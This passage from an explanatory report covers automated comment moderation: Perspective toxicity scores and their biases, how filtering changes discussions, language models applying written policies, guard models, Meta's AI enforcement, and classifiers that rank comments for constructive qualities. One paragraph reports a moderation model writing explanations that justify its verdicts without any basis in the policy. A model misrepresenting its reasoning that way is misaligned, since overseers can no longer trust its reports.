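One such weakness is that Jigsaw kept retraining the model without publishing a full record of the changes or letting users stay on an old version. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings used to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. About 10,000 prompts no longer counted as toxic and 232 newly did, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, although the texts had not changed. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a published ranking by toxicity. A news site that kept its threshold at 0.7 through such an update could have begun publishing comments that it used to hold back, without anyone on its staff deciding to do so.

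After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study how it behaved. Its errors also reached language models, because developers used it to filter training data and to grade the models' output.

### Whose comments the filter gets wrong

In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Abusive comments in the training data mentioned gay people more often than acceptable comments did, so the model learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. Jigsaw published this failure and worked on it openly. According to Rieder and Skop, its researchers listed 51 identity terms and inserted them into template sentences to see how the scores changed. They then added Wikipedia articles containing those terms to the training data as examples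 of acceptable text.

This worked well for the listed terms, but somebody had to choose them. Later documentation still included a warning that comments containing words such as "black", "muslim", "feminist", "woman" or "gay" sometimes scored higher than they should.

Other errors follow from scoring text without information about who wrote it. Hartmann and colleagues review studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves. The filter scores a gay man's use of such a word to greet a friend much as it scores a stranger's use of it to insult him. Perspective also over-flags African-American English, as do classifiers built by academics. Yet it misses much of the hatred directed at marginalised groups, particularly when the writer only implies it. Members of these groups can therefore lose their own harmless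 comments and still have to read abuse.

The errors also vary between languages. Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In one test, it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A site using almost any reasonable threshold would hide the English insult and publish the Hindi one.

Outsiders can measure these differences but can't establish their cause. The model may over-flag a dialect because of who the raters were, what instructions they got or which comments they saw, and Jigsaw did not document enough about any of these to show which. The choice of raters does matter. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, the odds that a person called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high if they identified as LGBTQ+, with other factors held constant. Raters' political beliefs also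 affect their answers. If Jigsaw averages ten ratings into one label, a minority of raters who read a comment differently can change that label only slightly.

Perspective's record looks bad partly because Jigsaw published so much of it. Hartmann and colleagues say that the amount of criticism Perspective received is not evidence that it was worse than closed systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Perspective outperformed academic hate speech models in realistic tests, though all of them did poorly.

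### What disappears along with the toxic posts

A perfectly accurate filter could still change what people talk about, because some subjects make people ruder than others. If toxic posts are more common in arguments about police violence than in arguments about zoning, a site that removes them will lose more of the discussion about police violence. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) develops a way to measure this loss and applies it to 5 million political tweets from the United States.

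They first converted each tweet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a language model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each tweet then becomes a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and the whole discussion becomes a cloud of points. They removed every tweet above a given toxicity score and compared the cloud before and after with a formula called the Bhattacharyya distance. For a single dimension it is:

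D = (m₁ − m₂)² / [4(s₁² + s₂²)] + ½ ln[(s₁² + s₂²) / (2s₁s₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after removal, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The first term grows if the centre of the discussion moves, and the second grows if its spread changes. If nothing changes, both terms are zero. If the average stays the same while the standard deviation falls from 10 to 8, the distance is about 0.012. The full version covers all 768 dimensions at once and accounts for how they vary together.

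A distance like 0.012 is hard to interpret on its own, so Habibi and colleagues compared it with the effect of removing tweets in other ways. Removing the same number of tweets at random left the distance at practically zero. Removing the 3% of tweets with a Perspective score above 0.8 changed the discussion about as much as deleting 4 randomly chosen topics out of 67. Those four topics made up about 6% of the tweets, so the toxicity filter changed the discussion roughly twice as much per tweet removed.

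About 96% of the change came from the spread. The remaining tweets were more alike, which suggests that the filter had removed many with unusual content. The filter most affected tweets that insulted politicians, but it also heavily affected discussions of racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter. Some of these effects probably result from Perspective's errors with identity terms. Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool produced similar results, but since Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, its similar results are weak evidence that the errors don't matter.

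To test whether the cloud changed only because swear words had vanished, Habibi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite toxic tweets in milder language instead of deleting them. Their average toxicity score fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and rewriting distorted the cloud less than deleting did. If toxic wording had been the whole explanation, the two methods should have changed the cloud equally. Habibi and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings to remove differences associated with toxicity, and deleting toxic tweets still had a substantial effect.

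Their examples show why a site shouldn't simply adopt rewriting as the solution. One tweet sarcastically thanked the Auschwitz museum for "hospitality" towards Jews and ended in open abuse. The rewritten version is politer but no less antisemitic, because it keeps the thanks and a hashtag praising Hitler and only replaces the abuse with "I have strong feelings about this topic." As Habibi and colleagues acknowledge, the distance measure doesn't distinguish between content that should be kept and content that shouldn't, so it counts losing a death threat the same as losing a rare political opinion.

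The browser experiment seems to point the other way, since hiding toxic posts left the mix of topics mostly unchanged. But the mix of topics is a coarse measure. It would stay exactly the same if a filter removed one side of the argument about immigration and an equal share of every other topic. Habibi and colleagues chose embeddings partly to detect changes of this kind, but their calculation leaves out how people would react to a filter. Some writers might tone down their posts, and others who had kept quiet might speak up.

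### How people react to filters and warnings

In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) looked for such reactions on Nextdoor, where neighbours talk under their real names. They ran two randomised trials with 100,000 users each. In the first, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after another user had reported them. Many people had already read them by then, so views fell by just 12%. In the second, Nextdoor scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them and hid from the feed those with a Perspective score of 0.70 or more, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

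People did not visit more often, write more or post less offensive material in either trial. The second trial found a change in only one of thirteen further measures, a slight drop in the average toxicity of the comments people saw. Grüning and Katsaros conclude that hiding posts silently does not change behaviour, because the writers never learn that the platform has acted.

Another possible explanation is that offensive content was so rare that removing nearly all of it barely changed users' feeds. The trial's figures imply that only about one in 1,700 posts and one in 400 comments that users saw were offensive by its standard. The browser extension, which had a much lower threshold, hid 7% of what people saw. Its users wrote posts and comments that were on average 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, even though the extension hid nothing they had written. People seem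 to pick up the tone of what they read, but a filter may have to remove a lot before they write differently.

Removing that much can harm readers. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, partly funded by Jigsaw, in which 664 people used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit. It hid posts with a Perspective score above 0.33. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression had risen by 0.15 standard deviations, and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding an equal share of posts at random had no such effect. The researchers suspect that many hidden posts came from people the users felt connected to, and that losing those posts made the users feel more alone. The effect was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where most conversation is between strangers. A newspaper's comment section is probably more like Reddit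 than Facebook in this respect, so its editors have less reason to worry.

Notifying the writer appears to work better than silently hiding a post. Grüning and Katsaros describe an earlier study of Facebook in which people who were notified that their comments had been removed became less likely to post similar ones. Hiding comments without notice had no significant effect. On Twitter, a large randomised trial tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it. People sent fewer of these replies and later wrote fewer offensive tweets. No one has yet tested hiding a post from others while telling its writer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to notify writers when they remove or demote a post, so this practice may become common there even without such a test.

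Companies report larger effects from warnings, but their figures are harder to interpret. Jigsaw says that 40% of users in a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy changed their comment after a warning based on its Perspective score, but a changed comment isn't necessarily better. At OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers, 44.7% of the people who edited their comments replaced or removed offensive words, and 7.6% rewrote the comment entirely. Jigsaw doesn't say in its announcement what the others, nearly half, did. The Twitter trial is better evidence because it followed what people who saw prompts wrote afterwards and compared them with a group that saw none.

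The filter's mistakes also lead to mistaken warnings, which can do more than delay some writers by a few seconds. A gay man who gets a warning whenever he mentions that he is gay may reasonably conclude that he isn't welcome there, and may leave the discussion even though the site never removed anything he wrote.

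## Language models that apply a written policy

An editor can write a moderation rule in ordinary words and send it to a language model with each comment. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with conventional classifiers, which policy staff can influence only through annotators' labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, such a classifier is never given the policy and has to infer the rule from what the labelled texts have in common.

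*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collects good labels. Policy staff label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers. Getting to a few thousand good labels usually takes several months. By contrast, the news site's editors could rewrite a rule in a minute and apply it to the next comment.

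### One call, step by step

Suppose the news site sends the dialysis comment to a language model. The request, or call, might contain these parts:

| Part | What the site puts there |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the comment below breaks the rule |
| Rule | Remove comments that demean other readers |
| Definition | To demean someone is to treat them as worth less than other people |
| Examples | Two comments the editors removed and two they kept |
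| Context | The article's headline and the comment being answered |
| Comment | The dialysis comment |
| Answer format | Keep or remove, a reason, and a confidence from 0 to 100 |

Ordinary software then acts on the answer. It might hide the comment if the model answers "remove" with a confidence of at least 80, and send it to an editor if the confidence is lower.

The amount of detail in a policy strongly affects how models apply it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models four versions of the social network Bluesky's rules. The shortest was a 242-word list of categories, and the longest was about 3,000 words and included reasons and exceptions. With only the list, models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the details roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 scores by up to 25%.

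Majumdar and colleagues found that, for the best model, ten typical past decisions per category worked about as well as the full policy, though they made each call to the model slower and more expensive. Using the past decisions most similar to the post under review made the results much worse, because the models then labeled too many posts rude.

Meta's template supplies a lot of context, including the account's name, self-description, country, follower count and recent posts. It then divides the policy into steps, and the model gives an answer at each one. For a reply on a news site, the comment it responds to probably matters more than the writer's follower count. Majumdar and colleagues showed their models each post without its thread, and they warn that the missing context matters particularly for labels such as "rude".

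The reason a model gives for its verdict isn't a reliable record of how it decided. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts during training, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. With a different training recipe, the explanations stayed long and orderly, but the model often wrote them to support the correct label without any basis in the policy. Adding rewards for good reasoning and suitable length raised one model's F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. An editor can still use the reason to spot a misreading of the rule.

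Whether a case goes to a person depends on the model's confidence, but a model that reasons before it answers tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, because its reasoning already contains the conclusion. Liu and colleagues got more useful scores by having the model make a first decision, answer specific questions about the content, and then decide again. On one task, this method raised the share of violations caught from 5% to 59%, with the threshold set so that 90% of flags were right.

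*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose models and found that all of them were overconfident. A single correction for each model, fitted on items with known answers, shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdicts. When people took over the half of the items that a model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell for every model. But two editors can't read half of 100,000 comments, so they would have to review a smaller share and accept a smaller improvement.

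### Who supplies the rules

Instead of writing its own policy, a site can use a guard model, a language model that a company has specialised for spotting unsafe text. Developers built many of these to check what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply. Several are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

| System | Where the rules come from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 14 hazard categories from the MLCommons consortium | Safe or unsafe, and a category |
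| ShieldGemma (Google) | A short written policy in the prompt | The probability that a text breaks it |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | A policy the site writes | A verdict and the reasoning |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI's fixed categories | A score for each category |
| Meta's in-house models | Meta's own policies | An answer for each step, a verdict and the reasoning |

Newer guard models include Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, which its developers trained to accept different policies.

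The supplied definitions vary in how specific they are. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, report that Llama Guard's hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. ShieldGemma's policy mentions racial slurs. OpenAI's endpoint defines harassment as content that promotes "harassing language towards any target", without defining "harassing". A site that uses the endpoint can choose its own threshold but can't change that definition.

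OpenAI says that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything. For its own products, OpenAI sometimes uses small, fast classifiers to pick out texts that the written policy might cover, and an in-house model called Safety Reasoner then judges those texts against the policy. The news site could similarly put a toxicity filter in front of its model. But comments that the filter rates as non-toxic would never be checked against the policy, so the editors would probably still publish a politely worded racist manifesto.

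### How accurate the models are

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 Bluesky posts that they had labelled themselves. The most realistic part of the test was a random sample of 1,000 posts, of which they labelled 2.7% as unsafe. Models given the full policy scored much higher on F1 than Bluesky's own moderation, which combines software and human moderators.

| System | Unsafe posts caught | Flags that were right | F1 |
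|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |

Bluesky missed most of the unsafe posts in this sample but flagged no safe ones, while nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were safe. A platform that considers wrongful removal much worse than a miss might reasonably prefer Bluesky's results. The sample contained fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so labeling a few posts differently would noticeably change these figures.

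Guard models did badly on the same posts. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, compared with 0.44 for the general model it is based on. With its own categories, it flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, though the annotators had found none of those posts unsafe. Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts.

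Hu's findings were more favorable to guard models, which raised fewer false alarms than general models, although several missed more of the harmful content outside the areas they were designed for. The difference probably comes from the test material. Hu drew largely on chatbot safety tests, in which about half the items were harmful, and this is closer to the job guard models were built for. Before choosing a guard model, an editor should therefore test it on the site's own comments.

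Models given the same instructions can also err in opposite directions. In Hu's tests, the small model Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the acceptable items, while OLMo 2 7B, also small, missed 54% of the harmful ones. The more recent GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged about 10% of acceptable items and missed 19% of harmful ones. If the news site switched models without changing its policy, its readers could think the policy had changed.

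### Small changes in wording

Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested how much the presentation of a policy matters. They had GPT-4o mini, now an old model, sort playlist requests into categories such as hate and self-harm. They changed the policy's punctuation, shortened it, padded it or broke it into bullet points, while keeping its meaning nearly the same. The bulleted version did best and the padded one worst.

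The version with altered punctuation and the shortened version were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but they produced different answers on some requests. A site that swapped one for the other would remove some posts it had previously allowed and allow some it had previously removed. Checking only overall accuracy would not reveal this change.

Larger changes to the policy can leave most verdicts unchanged. In the Bluesky test, 95% to 96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same when Majumdar and colleagues added or removed detail. At that rate, 4,000 to 5,000 verdicts would change for every 100,000 comments on the news site. If 2% of the comments are toxic, that is at least twice the number of toxic comments.

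*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes avoiding this sensitivity to small changes in wording or punctuation by taking the policy text out of the decision. Its system compares a new post with cases that already have labels and decides by a vote among those that are sufficiently similar. Moderators change the policy by relabeling cases. They can no longer change a rule by editing a sentence, and they still have to agree on the labels.

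### Meta's shift to AI enforcement

Meta has made the largest publicly known commitment to these systems. In 2025 it wrote that language models were starting to perform better than people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review that year. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some kinds of content.

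In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years, once the systems consistently outperformed its existing methods. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also said they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems had covered about 80 languages. People would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. Most of Meta's examples concerned scams, impersonation and solicitation. People disagree much less about what counts as a scam than about what counts as an insult, so these results are weak evidence of how the systems would handle incivility.

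That spring Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). On November 25, Aisha Down reported in the Guardian that the layoffs had severely affected the staff who review content. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes her account of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their people. Unnamed employees told the Guardian that the AI struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. One warned that automated systems can make mistakes at a greater scale because they work faster than people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). Another said that even users who know someone at Meta now find it very hard to reach anybody who can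 fix a mistake, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while results in some languages get worse. And if the error rate per decision falls by 13% while the number of decisions rises by 15%, users face about as many mistakes as before. Users also have a harder time getting mistakes corrected if fewer people handle complaints.

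The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation, responded soon after the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and their two fellow co-chairs welcome the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less harm to human reviewers, but they are uneasy about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms". They want regular audits based on actual performance and want Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders can see how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

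The Board has since consulted the public on language models in moderation. CyberWell's submission, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, describes an Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust and used a juice box emoji to stand for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A rule against praising genocide covers this video, but a model has to recognise the pun before it can apply the rule.

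Meta said in March that its Community Standards, the rules users have to follow, were not changing. But Hu found that two models can apply the same instructions very differently. Replacing human reviewers with a model could therefore change what people may post on Facebook even if the written rules stay the same.

### Two wordings of one civility rule

A written policy does not fully settle what a site means by "civil", but it improves on a toxicity score in one respect, since people can read the rule, argue about it and change it quickly. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the policy states the construct openly, but the operationalisation still includes the model, the layout of the prompt and the threshold.

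Suppose one of the news site's editors writes this rule:

> Remove comments that demean other readers.

The other editor thinks it is too vague and suggests what looks like a clearer version:

> Remove comments that insult other readers. Harsh criticism of what someone has done is allowed.

Under the first wording, a model could reasonably remove the dialysis comment because "Shame on you" treats the other reader as a bad person, or keep it because the shame is about a vote. The second wording favours keeping it, since voting to close a clinic is something the reader has done. The editors may therefore have decided whether the comment stays up, even if they believe they only clarified their rule.

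The second wording is also ambiguous. "You did that to save forty dollars a year" accuses the reader of greed, and a model could treat this as criticism of an action or as an insult to someone's character. The editors could add a sentence about guessing at people's motives, but the model would have to interpret that sentence too.

Similarly, in the Bluesky test, Gemma 4 labelled some posts "rude" that Qwen 3.5 classified as safe, although both models had the full policy. Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude", while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. Many of the disagreements may therefore have no agreed answer that a better model could learn.

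Changing the verb in a definition can also change what counts as hate speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) collects definitions from researchers and chatbots. One includes attributing a deficiency to a whole group, as in "all poor people are stupid". Gemini's refers to language that "attacks" people for things they can't control. A model applying Gemini's definition might not classify the sentence about poor people as hate speech, because poverty isn't among the definition's examples and a contemptuous remark may not count as an attack.

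Adding definitions to a prompt doesn't necessarily help a model tell cases apart. Chance and Chang tested this with 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Annotators from those groups judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming the writer belonged to the group. When the prompt included definitions of both uses, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 matched the annotators' judgments more often, but Llama 3 matched them less often. The models' explanations then used many words from the definitions, whichever verdict they gave.

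When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but they found no improvement in its ability to distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses. The model had become more lenient in general. The probability it assigned to a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. All these models are old, and newer ones may respond better to definitions.

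Whoever writes the prompt gains authority over moderation. On the news site, the editor who adds the sentence about harsh criticism decides how angry readers may be with one another. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that the editor isn't fully in charge, because the model's developer has usually given it instructions that take priority over the site's. They also worry that volunteer moderators, who work out what a rule means by discussing difficult cases, may lose that knowledge if a model handles those cases, and may start rewriting their rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist people in moderation decisions, since a model can't be held responsible for its mistakes.

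Palla and colleagues note that a bad decision can result from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or both, which makes it hard to say who is at fault. They recommend recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it. The editors could also keep a few hundred comments they have already decided on, retest them whenever they change the wording or the model, and read every verdict that changes.

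Publishing the prompt would also help commenters, although some moderators fear that it makes rules easier to evade. Under the second wording, the writer of the dialysis comment could appeal by citing the sentence that allows harsh criticism, whereas a writer whose comment is removed because of a toxicity score of 0.9 has no such sentence to cite.

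## Scoring comments for constructive qualities

Even if the news site's filter and written rule both worked perfectly, more than 90,000 acceptable comments a month would remain, and most readers look at only the first few under an article. Removal rules don't help editors choose which comments to show there, so Jigsaw and several academic groups have built classifiers that score comments for good qualities. A site can then put the highest-scoring ones first.

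Jigsaw added such scores to Perspective in April 2024 as "experimental bridging attributes", according to Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024). According to a news report excerpted by beSpacific, a legal research site, they arrived so late because earlier systems needed millions of labelled examples to detect even simple forms of toxicity, whereas large language models already recognise complex qualities and cost far less to adapt. *Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) describes a similar module for adhocracy+, an open-source platform for public consultations, that finds and highlights the most deliberative comments.

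### Seven qualities

Jigsaw based its attributes on research into conflict and online conversation. These are the definitions of five of them:

| Quality | What the comment does | Research behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Makes specific or well-reasoned points that give a fuller understanding of the topic, without disrespect or provocation | Studies of constructive news comments and of moral conflict |
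| Curiosity | Tries to clarify something, or asks a follow-up question, to understand a person or topic better | The same studies, and work on online disagreements |
| Respect | Shows regard or courtesy towards views that differ from the writer's | Work on politeness and on bridging |
| Compassion | Identifies with other people's feelings, or shows concern or support | Work on supportive language |
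| Personal story | Describes an experience of the writer or someone they know | Studies of constructive comments and of personal disclosure |

The other two are nuance, which means including several points of view or useful context, and affinity, which means pointing to interests or an outlook the writer shares with someone else.

In research on moral conflict, Kugler, Coleman and Fuchs (2011) compared constructive and destructive discussions of polarising issues. Jigsaw took from it the ideas of combining several perspectives in one's reasoning and asking questions to understand an opposing view. But the study was about discussions, and Jigsaw's classifiers score one comment at a time. A question that helps two people already talking may do nothing in a comment whose writer never returns to read the answers.

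Jigsaw also changed its names for the qualities. The table's definition of "reasoning" is the one Jigsaw's earlier experiment used for "constructive". An editor comparing scores from two versions of such a tool should therefore compare the definitions first.

### From raters to scores

Jigsaw had three to ten crowd raters judge whether each comment had a given quality and used the share who said it did as the label, the same method it had used for toxicity. It then trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model on thousands of these labelled comments.

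As with toxicity, the score estimates how likely a reader is to notice the quality, not how much of it the comment contains. In Jigsaw's example, the comment "What did you mean by that?" might score 0.8 for seeking understanding. A careful argument would score below 0.8 for reasoning if only half the raters recognised its reasoning.

Jigsaw measured the classifiers' accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen comment with a given quality scores higher than a randomly chosen comment without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. The classifiers reached 0.957 for personal stories, 0.873 for curiosity and 0.857 for constructiveness.

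Raters who never meet may understand a definition differently. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, some of them at Jigsaw, tried a slower method with seven American raters, who trained in small groups, helped to refine the definitions, and then met weekly to discuss difficult cases. Together they labelled 11,973 comments from news sites. The researchers compared their agreement with that of ordinary crowd raters on an earlier dataset of similar size, on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

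| Quality | Crowd raters | Raters who met |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Curiosity | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Empathy | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Alienation | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Moral outrage | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Alienation here means language that treats people as inferior or as outsiders. Agreement on respect was 0.49, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

Discussion improved agreement between raters most for curiosity and least for constructiveness, perhaps because it is easier to agree on whether a comment asks a follow-up question than on whether it makes a well-reasoned point. The two groups labelled different comments, so some of the improvement may come from the comments themselves. The raters also had a narrow range of political views. One described themselves as left of centre, and none as centrist or right of centre. People with similar politics who meet every week can come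 to agree on a reading that others would reject. One rater admitted that it was very difficult to remain unbiased about far-right politics.

The choice of comments could introduce another bias. Good qualities are rare, so the researchers used an existing model to find comments likely to have them. This saved money, but comments that were compassionate in ways the model didn't recognise were less likely to reach the raters, so a classifier trained on the raters' labels would be less likely to learn from them.

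### Re-ranking comments on two articles

In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, Emily Saltz and two colleagues at Jigsaw tested whether readers notice the difference. They used the classifiers for constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories because these were the most accurate they had, and left respect, compassion and nuance for later work.

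The final sample was 460 American news readers. Each saw mock-up comment sections for two New York Times articles, first a restaurant guide and then a political opinion piece, with ten comments per article. Each of three groups saw the ten comments that scored highest on one quality, chosen from 556 on the restaurant guide and 1,317 on the opinion piece. The control group saw comments in the order displayed on the newspaper's site, which the research paper elsewhere describes as newest first.

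On the politics article, two of the rankings improved readers' impressions. The first row uses a five-point scale and the others use four points:

| Average answer | Control | Constructiveness | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer would get hostile replies | 4.53 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Others would treat me with respect | 1.75 | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| The information is trustworthy | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
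| The comments are informative | 2.13 | 2.69 | 2.65 |
| The comments are interesting | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.59 |

The gains were about half a standard deviation for trustworthiness and a third of one for interest. Despite the paper's title, only the curiosity ranking produced a statistically significant gain in expected respect, and the average answer was still close to "not very confident". Readers of the constructiveness ranking also thought the commenters had somewhat more favourable attitudes to Republican voters. No ranking significantly changed how likely readers were to look at the comments on a similar article in future.

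Personal stories made no significant difference on the politics article, although they were the quality the classifier detected best. Some readers saw them as emotional or biased. On the restaurant article, stories made the comments seem more informative, while one reader complained that the curious comments gave no information. The dialysis comment would probably rank high for personal story, but the editors have little reason from this experiment to expect that such a ranking would improve a political thread.

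The experiment measured only perceptions. Nobody posted a comment, so it can't show whether a newcomer would have been treated with more respect. Each ranking was also represented by a single set of ten comments per article, so one or two memorable comments could have affected a whole group's answers. Jigsaw had built the classifiers it was testing, and the researchers recommended further tests on real platforms. Later experiments used the same attributes to re-rank social media feeds.

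### Language models as judges of deliberation

Political scientists were scoring debates by hand long before Jigsaw's attributes existed. Their best-known instrument is the Discourse Quality Index, introduced in 2003. According to *AQuA* (2024), it covers equality of participation, how well speakers justify their claims, what kind of interest they appeal to, respect, and constructive politics. Scoring tens of thousands of comments by hand would take too long, so researchers have turned to language models.

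Puschmann and three co-authors compared several open-weight models and chose the one with the best balance of accuracy, size and computing requirements to score their 64,223 German comments about climate change. ZeMKI's *New Publication from ComAI P6 Project* (2026) lists emotion, storytelling and humour among the wider, Type II qualities, which are hard for automated methods to detect. Writers often only hint at these qualities, and some are rare, so a classifier can miss nearly every instance and still look accurate. Puschmann's team still found that language models could detect them reliably.

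Judging how well a comment is justified may be harder. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored turns in simulated debates. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71 on whether a turn responded to an earlier point, 0.66 on respect, 0.43 on whether the speaker appealed to the common good, and 0.27 on the level of justification. On justification, Claude and Gemini each agreed with a third model, GPT-6-sol, barely more than chance would predict.

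People had trouble scoring justification too. Two of the researchers scored 105 turns with the same rubric, which rates justification from 0 to 3. In the first round of debate, one gave an average of 1.97 and the other 2.66. By the third round, their averages had fallen to 1.11 and 2.14. Both found that the reasoning got worse, even though they disagreed about how good it was. A site could similarly use one model's scores to follow a trend, as long as it doesn't change models partway through.

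*Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (2025) found that newer methods generally do better than older ones, but how much better depends strongly on the quality being measured, and models of the same type vary widely. A model that measures civility well may therefore not be good at recognising reasons.

### When the empty comment wins

Suppose two people comment on the plan to close the clinic. The first writes:

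> Thank you all for sharing. I can see there are strong feelings on both sides, and I'd love to understand how everyone got here.

The second writes:

> Nonsense. The county's own report says ambulances will take 22 minutes to reach the east side instead of 9. Read it before you vote.

The news site ranks comments by the plain average of Jigsaw's seven attributes. With these invented but plausible scores, the first comment wins easily:

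| Quality | Polite comment | Blunt comment |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Curiosity | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Respect | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Compassion | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Personal story | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Nuance | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Affinity | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The average hides a trade-off that the editors might have wanted to discuss. Several of the attributes reward a friendly manner, so friendliness raises a comment's score several times, while the ambulance times count only once. If the other six attributes keep a weight of 1, reasoning needs a weight of more than 4.2 for the blunt comment to score higher. Because the definition of reasoning excludes disrespect, "Nonsense" might lower the blunt comment's reasoning score to 0.50, and reasoning would then need a weight of almost 8.

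The editors could instead require a reasoning score of at least 0.5 before considering the other qualities. This would stop the polite comment, but also a comment that only asks whether the county will pay for a shuttle.

*AQuA* combines 20 separate scores into one, weighting each by how closely experts' ratings of that quality match non-experts' impressions of how deliberative a comment is. Editors can still see the separate scores, which makes it easier to find out why a comment ranked where it did. But the weights depend on the non-experts' impressions, which politeness may also have influenced.

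Changing the weights would not help the editors determine whether the ambulance figures are true. A classifier that reads only the comment can recognise that it cites a report, but has little basis for telling a real report from an invented one.

Practised writers are likely to benefit from this. Public speakers' climate comments were scored as more rational and civil than other users'. The speakers may argue better, or they may write in a style that the model associates with good argument, and the scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations. Longer comments may also score higher. In the Jigsaw experiment, the comments ranked highest for constructiveness were typically longer than those in the other groups, and many readers found them tiring.

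### Imitating the markers

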